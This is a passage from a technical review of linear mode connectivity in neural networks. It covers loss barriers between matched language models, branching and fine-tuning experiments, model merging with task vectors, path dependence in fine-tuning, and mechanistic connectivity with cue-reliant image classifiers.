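Transforming both models makes no new connections possible. If A is rotated by G_A and B by G_B, every network on the line between them computes the same function as if A had stayed fixed and B had been rotated by G_B G_Aᵀ. Li and Shen prove that this holds for the other symmetries too. Yet for their pair of language models with 160 million weights, transforming both models gave a barrier of 0.18, compared with 0.27 for an otherwise identical one-sided version and 0.39 for Theus and colleagues' method. The two-sided search is evidently easier for gradient descent, so some of the barrier left by earlier methods remained because the search failed to find a better transformation, and the same may be true of some of the barrier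 that remains now.

Li and Shen did not train the models they joined. They took pairs of published models with the same architecture:

- The Pythia language models come in matching pairs. One model of each pair learned from the Pile, a large text collection, and the other from the same collection with duplicates removed, for about 300 billion tokens each. The two models of a pair therefore saw largely the same text.
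- Two language models with 1.8 billion weights learned from different collections, one from the Pile and one from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.
- The third language pair is OLMo-7B and OLMo-7B-Twin-2T, from the Allen Institute for AI.
- In each pair of vision transformers, one model learned from the larger ImageNet-21k dataset and then from ImageNet-1k, and the other only from ImageNet-1k.

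They learned the transformations for the language models on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on its test set. The table gives the results for the language models, with perplexities rounded.

| Pair (number of weights) | Barrier before matching | Barrier after | Perplexity at the ends | Highest perplexity on the matched line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 9.89 | 0.86 | 139 and 166 | 353 |
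| Pythia, 70 million | 5.90 | 0.06 | 63 and 66 | 69 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71 and 65 | 82 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 | 22 and 24 | 34 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 | 18 and 18 | 22 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 5.91 | 0.19 | 16 and 18 | 20 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13 and 13 | 16 |
| Different data, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 | 16 and 15 | 27 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 | 11 and 12 | 52 |

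Li and Shen call the barrier at 160 million weights "near-zero" and those of the billion-weight models "small", but the 160-million and 6.9-billion Pythia pairs have the same barrier. A barrier of 0.18 means that perplexity at the worst point on the line is about 20% higher than at the ends. Among the Pythia models, the barrier does not appear to grow with size, which counts against Tran and colleagues' suggestion about complexity. The OLMo pair has the highest barrier in the table, almost three times that of the pair trained on different text. Li and Shen mention training data, initialization and the course of training as possible reasons but do not separate their effects.

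Weight matching alone did little to help these models, even with the rotation included. It lowered the barrier of the 160-million pair only from 6.28 to 6.04 and raised that of the 410-million pair from 4.99 to 5.65. Weight matching does not use the loss, and neither does the method of Tran and colleagues, so adding the rotation might not have helped them find low-loss lines on large datasets.

The two largest vision transformers, both ViT-L, had ImageNet accuracies of 85.8% and 83.0%. Accuracy never fell below 69.4% on the matched line between them, but it fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, on the unmatched line. Even with matching, accuracy dropped nearly 14 percentage points below that of the worse model, far more than the two points Frankle and colleagues allowed for a flat path. The drop was larger for the smaller vision models, whose accuracy fell to 63.8% and 56.1%.

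### What a learned line proves

Each end of the matched line computes the same function as the published model it came from, apart from rounding. The low barrier is therefore a property of the original models' functions, not of where training left their weights. Perplexity reached 558 on the line between the unmatched Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights, so the two were not in the same linear basin. Li and Shen found new coordinates in which the line between them is fairly flat.

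Part of the result carries over to the original weights. Rotations, rescalings and invertible maps with positive determinant are continuous symmetries, so they can be applied gradually without changing the loss. Once the normalization is converted, a curved path can therefore run from A's weights to their transformed version, along the matched line, and back through B's transformation, with no higher barrier than the line has. However, the path ends at a copy of B whose heads and neurons are reordered and whose residual stream may be reflected. Continuous symmetries can't undo these discrete changes, so reaching the original B would take something else, such as the spare neurons in Kuditipudi and colleagues' construction.

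The search also has many adjustable numbers. For each Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the rotation and the maps between values and outputs alone contain about 25 million. Li and Shen fit the transformations by descending the loss on about 160 million tokens of Wikipedia text, which probably made the networks between the ends of the line better at predicting that text. A tenth of the way along the line from either end, the perplexity is below 10, compared with about 13 at the ends, while the unmatched line has no such dip. The ends themselves cannot improve because the transformations preserve their functions.

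The dip makes the barrier look smaller, because the definition compares the highest point with the ends. The barrier on this line is 0.18, but the loss rises by 0.48 from the lowest point of the dip. For the 160-million pair, the rise from the lowest point is 0.60.

The barriers were measured on held-out articles, so fitting to the search text does not explain the whole result. But the held-out articles are of the same kind as that text, and the connection is much weaker on other tasks. Li and Shen gave the 1-billion Pythia pair three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. On the science questions of SciQ, the original model scored 83.9%, the average of the matched models 64.4%, and the average of the unmatched models 35.5%. On PIQA, a two-choice test of practical physical knowledge, the scores were 71.0%, 56.4%, and 54.4%, so the matched average did little better than guessing.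 Li and Shen attribute the gap to their limited training budget and the lack of such tasks in the search, and they expect more training to narrow it.

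## Networks that share part of their training, and fine-tunes of one pretrained model

Two networks that train together for a while before they separate often need no neuron matching. To find out how long they must stay together, Frankle and colleagues ran a branching experiment:

1. Start a network from random weights and train it for k steps.
2. Copy it, and train both copies to the end on the same data. Each copy gets its own random order of examples and its own random changes to the images.
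3. Measure the error along the straight line between the two finished copies.
4. Repeat for many values of k.

When the copies separated before any training (k = 0), the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest, LeNet, which has 266,000 weights and was trained on MNIST. LeNet's error rose by less than one percentage point. Identical starting weights are therefore not enough to put two runs in the same linear basin. The larger networks all met the two-point threshold when the copies separated at some later point in training.

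| Network and data | Earliest branch that gave linearly connected copies | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Before training | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On the training data, ResNet-50 had to train longer before branching, and Inception-v3 did not reach the threshold at any branching point in the experiment.

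Copies that branch later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. Frankle and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by giving both copies a full-length training run after the branch, with the learning rate schedule starting over. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones, so they depend on the state of the network when it branches rather than on the training time left. Early training determines which linear basin a run ends in, though its final position within that basin still depends on later noise.

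### How small a difference is enough

Frankle and colleagues' copies train on different batches at every step after the branch, so a barrier could come from this continuing noise or from the network's own sensitivity to small changes. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) removes the noise. Both copies train on the same examples in the same order with the same image augmentations, and the computation is deterministic. They differ only by one small change to one copy's weights at a chosen step.

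For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing the weights by 0.01% of their initial scale at the start of training led to a large barrier between the trained copies. Changing a single weight by less than the variation that hardware normally introduces was enough. The same change 0.5% of the way through training led to a much smaller barrier. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale had any visible effect. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, unlike in a simple chaotic system.

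Increasing the learning rate more slowly at the start of training made runs more stable, as did using a wider, shallower network. Even with both, a change at the very start of training still led to a barrier. The paper's main text lists larger batches as stabilizing, but an appendix links them to higher barriers.

Neuron matching did not lower the barriers between the copies. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies compute different functions, rather than only ordering their neurons differently. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because weight matching also leaves a barrier between separately trained ResNet-20s of ordinary width. But a comparison of the copies' internal activity also supports their interpretation. Earlier and larger changes made the last hidden layers less similar, and less similar copies had higher barriers.

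### Pretrained networks

Fine-tuning resembles a branching experiment in which the networks share a very long period of training and the data change at the branch. Neyshabur and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on separate datasets of chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They also trained networks from random weights on the same data.

The straight line between two fine-tunes had no barrier, and some points on it did slightly better than either fine-tune. The line between two networks trained from random weights had a clear barrier, even when both started from the same random weights. The fine-tunes also made similar mistakes and had similar features. On a 0-to-1 scale of feature similarity, the first block of layers scored 0.82 between two fine-tunes on the X-rays and 0.009 between two networks trained from random weights. In the last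 block, the scores were 0.16 and 0.04.

| Data | Distance between two fine-tunes | Distance between two fresh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick drawings | 219 | 777 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |

Model soups, which Mitchell Wortsman and co-workers introduced in 2022, use this flat region. A soup is made by fine-tuning one pretrained model many times on the same task, with different random seeds and training settings, and averaging the resulting weights. The soup is a single network, so it takes less compute to run than an ensemble, which runs every one of its networks on each input. A soup has to perform better than the networks averaged to make it, which linear mode connectivity alone does not guarantee.

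For image models, the most accurate point in weight space often lies between fine-tunes, according to a 2025 tutorial on model merging by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone. Soups, which average the weights of fine-tunes, helped much less in text classification in Thaman's Stanford student project, *Effects of Pre-training and Fine-tuning Time on the Linear Connectivity*.

### Merging fine-tuned language models

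Most current merging combines models that learned different things. The usual tool is the task vector, the difference τ = θ − θ₀ between a fine-tune θ and the pretrained model θ₀. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors of several fine-tunes to the pretrained weights, each with a coefficient:

θ_merged = θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

With n fine-tunes and every coefficient equal to 1/n, this is the plain average of their weights.

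A merge of this kind can perform poorly even if there is no barrier. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 on its own task and model B has a loss of 1.0 on that task. The absence of a barrier guarantees only that the average of A and B has a loss of at most 0.6 on A's task, which may be too high for anyone who wants A's skill.

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested merging under realistic conditions. They took four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and twelve public fine-tunes of each, made by different developers with overlapping and sometimes conflicting aims. For each base model, they merged random subsets of two to ten fine-tunes (15 subsets of each size) and also all twelve, then scored the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks.

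Of the six merging methods, only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest, reliably produced a model that outperformed the base model and every fine-tune that went into it, though the gains were limited. The newer methods, which are designed to remove conflicts between task vectors, mostly brought no notable improvement even over the base model. One of them, TIES, keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and discards those whose sign disagrees with the majority.

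The number and variety of tasks also affect how well merging works. Raffel and colleagues, citing earlier studies, report that merged models fall further behind a model trained on all the tasks together as the number of tasks grows, and that the gap is smaller for larger models.

The settings used in training also affect whether a merge works. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, combine several of them in one number, the effective noise scale:

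S = η / (B(1 − μ))

Here η is the learning rate, B the batch size and μ the momentum, the share of the previous update that carries over into the next. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves S unchanged. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the benefit of merging first rose and then fell as S increased, and networks trained with too high a learning rate did not merge at all.

Below that point, averaging helped more when the learning rate was higher. Averaging two networks trained at a learning rate of 0.2 raised accuracy by 1.2%, compared with 0.2% at a rate of 0.01, although the single networks had about the same accuracy, 75%. A very small language model showed the same tendency for learning rate and weight decay. Among fine-tunes of a pretrained model, those trained with moderately more noise merged best with each other but less well with fine-tunes trained at a different noise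 level. Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers, so the best value of S for a large language model is unknown.

### Fine-tunes trained by reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning trains it on answers it writes itself, making those that earn a high reward, such as correct solutions to math problems, more likely. Developers now use both methods. The evidence is mixed on whether models trained by reinforcement learning share a linear basin.

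The clearest positive result comes from comparing two ways of training on the same sequence of tasks. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, scores several answers to the same question against each other. Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and move towards those that earned more reward. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports no significant barrier on the line between the two resulting models at any stage of training, and models along the line often matched or beat the two at its ends. But the test covered accuracy at only three points between the ends, so it could have missed a narrow barrier.

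*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares fine-tuning methods that learn from a fixed set of answers. Along the line from a supervised fine-tune to one trained with an offline version of GRPO, the loss rises steadily from 2.06 to 4.93. The paper places both models in one basin because the loss has no hump between them, although the GRPO model is a worse solution by this measure.

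The same paper reports a sharp barrier on the line to a model trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but the evidence is hard to interpret. The reported losses rise all along that line (3.82, 7.06 and 8.64), so they could partly reflect a high loss at the DPO end. The measure also puts DPO models at a disadvantage, because it scores how well a model predicts the final answer straight after the question. DPO models usually write long reasoning first, with a median of 5,100 characters against 1,100 for supervised fine-tunes. The paper maintains that interpolation ruins the model even after allowing for length.

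Results on merging also conflict. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) merged two 7-billion-weight models trained with reinforcement learning and tested the merged models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Every standard method, including plain averaging, lowered accuracy, whereas merging two supervised fine-tunes raised it. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had more success merging two specialists on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The base model completed 6.6% of the tasks, while the specialists, their merges and a jointly trained model all completed between 12% and 16%, with no significant differences between them. The merges may have matched joint training, but the benchmark could not have detected a difference of a few points.

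Reinforcement learning produces unusual task vectors, which could explain some of the failures without any barrier. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) finds that these vectors are sparse, meaning that many weights do not change at all, and that existing merging methods are poorly suited to them. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) reports that the task vectors from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning differ about 30-fold in size. The average of two such vectors is very close to half the longer one and contains the shorter one only at half strength, so a behavior that needs its full change would be lost.

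### Kirk's argument that fine-tuning is path-dependent

If two runs of the same fine-tuning can end in different linear basins, the resulting models may also behave differently in new situations. Training is path-dependent if chance details such as the order of the examples change what the final model does. Robert Kirk's *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* argues that large language models are prone to this. Kirk wrote the argument in about two hours and presents it as speculation that experiments could test.

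Kirk's argument starts from studies suggesting that linearly connected models use similar mechanisms. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that separate fine-tunes of the language model BERT often have a barrier between them and fall into a few basins. Fine-tunes of RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer and on more data, do not. Fine-tunes of T5, another language model with long pretraining, also tend to be connected. Kirk infers that whether fine-tunes are connected depends on how close pretraining came to convergence, the point where further training barely lowers the loss.

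Large language models usually pass through their training text only once, which leaves them far from convergence. Kirk therefore expects their fine-tunes to rely on different mechanisms, as BERT's do. He suggests that longer pretraining makes one set of features clearly the most useful, so every fine-tune uses it.

If Kirk is right, developers could not predict how a model will generalize from knowing how it was trained, and they would have to inspect its internal workings. The variety would also help someone who trains several models and keeps only those that pass an inspection, because that method needs the models to differ.

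The studies Kirk cites suggest that connected models use similar mechanisms. They support his conclusion less directly than he needs, because it requires that disconnected models use different mechanisms. That is not always true, since two copies of a network with their neurons in different orders use the same mechanisms but can have a high loss barrier between them.

Comparing BERT with RoBERTa is also a poor test of the effect of longer pretraining, because RoBERTa was trained with larger batches and higher learning rates as well as about ten times as much data. Thaman compared BERT with a smaller and a larger RoBERTa, fine-tuning each on two text classification tasks with two random seeds and 10% of the data. The barrier between the two fine-tuned copies of each model fell during fine-tuning, and it fell most for the larger RoBERTa. On paraphrase recognition, it fell by 0.0044 for BERT,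 0.0119 for the smaller RoBERTa and 0.0132 for the larger one.

This is weak evidence. The tables show how much the barrier changed but not how high it was, although the text describes the remaining gaps as large, with the smallest for the larger RoBERTa. Two copies of one pretrained model should have almost no barrier before fine-tuning begins, so it is unclear what the barriers fell from. The two RoBERTa models also differ in size, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of pretraining.

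Kwok and colleagues provide a better test, because they fine-tuned the same model from different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned two copies of MultiBERT from each of three points (20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps), with one copy changed slightly and the same data order for both. On two of five language tasks, the version pretrained longest had the highest barriers. Longer pretraining also led to higher barriers for OLMo-1B, which they fine-tuned on GSM8K from points between 4 billion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Image classifiers pretrained on CIFAR instead became more stable with longer pretraining, as Kirk would predict. Kwok and colleagues suspect that very long pretraining makes language models brittle, but they did not test this.

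MultiBERT also undermines the comparison between BERT and today's models. According to Kwok and colleagues, MultiBERT was pretrained with about 100 passes through the text. If BERT's fine-tunes split after that many passes, then training on a single pass cannot be what makes a large language model's fine-tunes split.

*Diffract* (2026) gives evidence closer to Kirk's view, finding that models were easier to combine after more pretraining. It takes models with 1 and 7 billion weights at several points in pretraining, continues each on different kinds of text, such as math, code or instructions, for 20 billion tokens, and tests mixtures of the resulting models. After 20 billion tokens of pretraining, the mixtures did worse than a straight line between the quality of the two models being mixed. After 400 billion, they were about level with that line. After 4 trillion, they were slightly above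 it for the smaller model and clearly above it for the larger one.

The results after 4 trillion tokens also count against Kirk's pessimism about large models, because these fine-tunes can evidently be combined without a barrier. But part of the trend may come from the experiment's design. The continuation was as long as all of pretraining in the first case and only 0.5% as long in the last, so the models in the last case had much less opportunity to change relative to what they had already learned. Even the best mixtures did worse than a model trained directly on the combined text.

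These experiments do not support a general rule that pretraining closer to convergence makes fine-tuning less path-dependent. Longer pretraining may also affect the barrier between two runs on one task differently from the quality of a mixture of models trained on different text.

### What keeps fine-tunes in one linear basin

*Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives two reasons why fine-tunes of a large model should interpolate well. They share a long training history, and the model has far more weights than its tasks need. The paper adds that neither reason guarantees that a given merge is safe. Neither explains how a shared history keeps the loss flat along the line between fine-tunes. The fine-tunes might stay close together, the network might respond almost linearly to small weight changes, or the fine-tunes might reuse the same features.

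The distance between two networks does not by itself explain whether there is a barrier between them. In Neyshabur and colleagues' experiment on chest X-rays, two fine-tunes were 200 apart and two networks trained from scratch were 255 apart. These distances are similar, but only the networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues found that barriers rose with distance among image classifiers trained from scratch, but had little or no relation to distance among BERT fine-tunes.

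Near-linear behavior would be enough on its own. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the network's output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This is a linear function of θ, so with the usual convex losses no straight line between two fine-tunes can have a barrier. The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows how quickly the approximation improves at short range. The line from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) has a barrier of 0.016. From (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.909), a step about a tenth as long in a, the barrier is about 0.000005, roughly 3,000 times lower.

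The same idea explains why adding task vectors can work. If each of two fine-tunes takes a single gradient step from θ₀, their task vectors are −η∇L₁(θ₀) and −η∇L₂(θ₀), and the sum is exactly one step of joint training on L₁ + L₂. With more steps, each fine-tune computes its gradients at its own weights, so the sum only approximates joint training. Crisostomi develops this into a theory of task vectors as approximate gradients, and points out that a fine-tune's skill at its own task does not predict how well it will merge.

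However, ordinary fine-tuning is not close enough to linear for this to be the whole explanation. Raffel and colleagues ask whether task vectors work because fine-tuning is inherently linear and answer "Not really!", citing a study by Guillermo Ortiz-Jimenez and co-workers. In that study, forcing fine-tuning to be linear improved the merged models. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore departs from linearity enough to make merging worse, but the resulting models can often still be merged.

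Feature reuse could explain this. Pretraining gives each neuron a role, and two fine-tunes that keep those roles have matching neurons in matching positions. Their weights and activations then stay close, and under that condition averaging the weights also averages the features. The similarity scores for the X-ray networks fit this explanation. So does the branching experiment, in which copies share a basin only if they branch after training has begun to shape the network. When Kwok and colleagues applied weight matching to pairs of fine-tuned BERT models and vision transformers, the best order it found was the one the neurons already had.

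That last result also shows that the explanation is incomplete, because some of those BERT pairs had barriers even though their neurons were in the same places. A pretrained model has many features that could solve a new task, and two fine-tunes can rely on different ones. A fine-tune can also keep using a shortcut the pretrained model learned, even when the shortcut no longer helps on the new training data.

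## Equal loss, different mechanism

Fine-tunes that rely on different features can fit the same training data equally well, so you can't tell from the training loss alone which features a network uses. In the earlier model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, if the two features always agree in training, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss. For example, if every training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and target 1, the loss is zero at every point (1 − t, t) on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

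On a test input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, again with target 1, the model outputs 1 − t, so its error is t. The error grows steadily from 0 at one end of the line to 1 at the other, while the training loss stays at zero. The model relies entirely on x₁ at the first end and entirely on x₂ at the second.

### Mechanisms as lists of invariances

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) define a network's mechanism by its invariances. They treat each image as generated from separate factors, such as the shape of the object and the background. A network is invariant to a factor if its loss does not rise when they change that factor at random and keep the other factors and the label the same. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors.

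In the two-feature example, (1, 0) is invariant to x₂ and (0, 1) is invariant to x₁, so the two solutions are mechanistically dissimilar. All the models between them depend on both features, so they are dissimilar to both solutions. Lubana and colleagues also define mechanistic connectivity, a stronger condition that requires the loss to stay low along the path on the original data and on every altered version of it. The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) does not meet this condition.

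The definition is coarse. The solutions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) count as similar because neither is invariant to either feature, yet their errors on the test input above are 0.1 and 0.9.

Testing one setting at a time can also mislead. Lubana and colleagues argue that a network invariant to each of two settings must be invariant to changing both at once. Their proof applies the invariance to inputs that have already been altered, but the definition only requires it on the original data. Suppose three yes-or-no features always agree in training and a network takes their majority vote. Changing any one feature leaves the network's answer correct, so it passes every single-feature test, but changing two can make it wrong.

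### Networks that rely on a cue

Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to standard image datasets to obtain networks with known mechanisms. In CIFAR-10, the cue is a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position depends on the class. In CIFAR-100, the color of the box gives the first digit of the class number and its position gives the second. A third dataset, Dominoes, joins each CIFAR-10 image to a clothing image from the matching class of Fashion-MNIST. These cues are much easier to learn than the objects in the images, so networks trained on these datasets tend to rely on the cues.

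The researchers then tested each network on four versions of the test images: with the cue, without it, with a random cue, and with the correct cue on a random image. A network that relies on the cue does badly when the cue is random and well when the image is random.

They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks on images with and without cues, then looked for paths between the two kinds of network. Both kinds are solutions on the images with cues, because a network that never learned to use the box isn't affected by it. Garipov and colleagues' curve-training method easily found quadratic paths with low loss, but the straight paths had loss barriers, even after activation matching.

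The networks along each curve responded differently to the altered images, so the mechanism changed while the loss stayed low. A curve trained on one version of the data did not keep the loss low on the other versions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) likewise describes the points on connecting curves as different functions, not symmetric copies of one function.

### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place

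Developers often try to remove an unwanted habit by fine-tuning a model on clean data. To test this, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without cues. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original on the images with cues and still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks and the fine-tuned network ignored the cue.

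The one exception was a cue that had matched the label on every training image, where even a small learning rate led to a barrier and a new mechanism. That original network had learned nothing about the objects, so it had no features that could help with clean images. In the other cases, the network already had some useful object features, so fine-tuning could lower the loss on clean images without removing its sensitivity to the box. Clean images contain no boxes, so responding to boxes doesn't raise the loss on them.

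In this experiment, the large learning rate could have produced the barrier and the new mechanism separately. A large learning rate moves the weights further, and Lubana and colleagues describe it as nearly equivalent to training from scratch when the clean dataset is small. Their next experiment is a better test because it creates the barrier on purpose.

### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) trains a network to do well on clean data while forcing it out of the linear basin of the original network. Let θ_C be the original network, which relies on the cue, and θ the network in training. The method minimizes the sum of three terms:

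L_CBFT = L_clean + L_barrier + (1/K) L_invariance

Here K is the number of classes.

- L_clean is the ordinary classification loss of θ on a small set of images without cues.
- L_barrier is the average of |1 − L((1 − t)θ + tθ_C)| over random values of t between 0 and 1, with L measured on images with cues. It is smallest when the loss on the line between the two networks is about 1. The target of 1 is needed because the classification loss has no upper limit and training could otherwise raise it forever.
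- L_invariance compares the activations just before the output layer. For each class, it takes the average activations on images with cues and on images without them, and adds up the squared differences. It is zero if the cue doesn't change a class's average.

The researchers trained each original network on 47,500 images, some with cues, and kept 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original images had a cue. A network that does not use the cue should have about the same accuracy in the first three columns and about 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, in the last.

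| Method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning does slightly better than CBFT on clean images, but its accuracy falls to 23.6% when the cue is random, while CBFT's stays at 73.4%. Training a new network on the 2,500 clean images alone reaches only 47.5%, so CBFT keeps much of what the original network had learned.

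Lubana and colleagues describe the resulting networks as completely invariant to the cue. This is roughly true for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, again with cues on 60% of the images, accuracy after CBFT was 42.7% without the cue, 65.0% with it and 36.4% with a random cue. When the image was random, the network still predicted the class indicated by the cue 14.6% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

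Without the barrier term, CBFT still had 69.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a random cue. But its accuracy was 93% with the correct cue and 24.4% with a random image, so it remained sensitive to the box. On CIFAR-100, removing the barrier term cut accuracy with a random cue from 36.4% to 17.5%.

On Dominoes, the barrier term alone made the network worse in a different way. The network learned to treat the cue as evidence against the class it indicated, which also produces a barrier. As a result, its accuracy was 74.2% without the cue but only 40.4% with the correct cue.

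The two-feature model explains this side effect. Suppose fine-tuning starts from θ_C = (0, 1) and uses clean data with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and target 1, which requires w₁ = 1. The intended solution is (1, 0), but the line from there to θ_C has zero loss on the original data, so the barrier term is not satisfied. Training can lower this term only by moving w₂ away from zero, for example to −2, which makes the model respond to the second feature in reverse. The invariance term opposes this by pulling w₂ back to zero. CBFT can therefore work as designed only if a barrier already separates the two mechanisms. The image experiments had such a barrier, but the two-feature model shows that this is not guaranteed.

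### The conjecture and its converse

Based on these experiments, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks have dissimilar mechanisms if no straight low-loss line joins them, even after correcting for symmetries such as the order of neurons.

The two-feature example shows that the converse is false, because networks with dissimilar mechanisms can have a straight low-loss line between them. Such a line therefore doesn't prove that two networks work the same way. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions of this kind, since one can interpolate between any two solutions of a system of linear equations y = Wx, whatever mechanisms they use.

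The converse also fails for networks with hidden neurons. Suppose networks A and B each have two linear hidden units. In A, the first unit passes on x₁ with input and output weights of 1, and the second unit has zero weights. In B, the second unit passes on x₂ in the same way, and the first has zero weights. As in the earlier example of a linear network with two hidden units, the straight line between them has a barrier of 0.25. Swapping the units of B puts both computations in the first unit, so the networks along the line output (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂ and have zero training loss. The barrier came from the order of the neurons, and matching them removed it without making the mechanisms more similar.

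The conjecture also has exceptions. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two ReLU networks that compute the same function on every input, and so have the same invariances, but no reordering of their neurons gives a straight low-loss line between them. Given this example, the conjecture can hold only if it is limited to solutions that SGD finds. Even then, as with Kwok and colleagues' copies, a barrier is weak evidence of different mechanisms when the matching method may have missed the right order.

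Lubana and colleagues also present a theorem in support of the conjecture, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units whose output weights are all equal and positive. However, the theorem concerns the converse, that if two solutions rely on features of different complexity, no reordering gives a straight low-loss line between them. A feature's complexity is roughly the number of linear pieces a ReLU network needs to compute the label from it.

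In the proof, the input is fixed, and each unit's contribution to the output is a convex function of position on the line. A sum of convex functions can stay constant only if each of them changes linearly, so no unit can switch from clearly on to clearly off if the output is constant. Networks that use features of different complexity tend to have different patterns of active units, so some unit has to switch and the output changes.

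Suppose the label is 0 or 1, x₁ equals the label, and x₂ is 0 when the label is 0 and either 1 or −1 when the label is 1. One network computes ReLU(x₁), and another computes ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂), which is the absolute value of x₂. With only two hidden units, no network that uses x₁ alone has a zero-loss straight line to the second network. A third unit makes such a line possible. In the first network, the third unit computes ReLU(x₁) and the other two have zero input weights. In the second, the third unit has zero input weights and the other two compute ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). If all output weights are 1 in both networks, the output on the line is (1 − t)x₁ + t|x₂|, which equals the label on all the training data.

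The theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that the networks have no idle units. This matters because very wide networks may have many nearly idle units. In Ito and colleagues' account, the average of two such networks runs both computations side by side, as the three-unit network does.

Lubana and colleagues tested their prediction on trained networks with 512 hidden units, using artificial data with two features, one much simpler than the other. Each feature was enough to predict the label. Networks trained on both features relied only on the simpler one. They were linearly connected to networks trained on that feature alone but not to networks trained on the complex one, even after neuron matching. Two networks that both relied on the complex feature became linearly connected after matching. Both the conjecture and its converse held in this experiment.

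### An objection to the existence proof

Lubana and colleagues found the curves between cue-reliant and cue-free networks experimentally. They also claim more generally that, given enough spare capacity, a continuous low-loss path always connects two solutions with dissimilar mechanisms. Their proof relies mainly on *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, which shows that one extra neuron per layer is enough to connect the solutions.

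A commenter on the forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* objected that this proof fails. The earlier theorem assumes that the smallest network fitting the data is unique except for the order of its neurons. If only one solution exists up to reordering, there are no solutions with different mechanisms to connect.

The objection is correct. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* states the uniqueness assumption. Its further result that the connected set contains all the zero-loss solutions requires data that covers the whole input space. All zero-loss networks then compute the same function on every input, so none of them can rely on a cue that another ignores. Lubana and colleagues leave out the uniqueness assumption when they restate the theorem, and they write that the data distribution plays no role in its proof.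 But the distribution is crucial, as the two-feature example shows. The data there covers a single point, and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits it.

The commenter later issued a correction, noting that the proof also cites Nguyen's *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, which establishes the claim only for networks with a layer of at least two hidden neurons per training example. The claim is therefore true for some extremely wide networks, but one extra neuron per layer is not known to be enough. For networks of ordinary size, the evidence that different mechanisms are connected comes from the curves themselves.

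### BERT fine-tunes that fall into clusters

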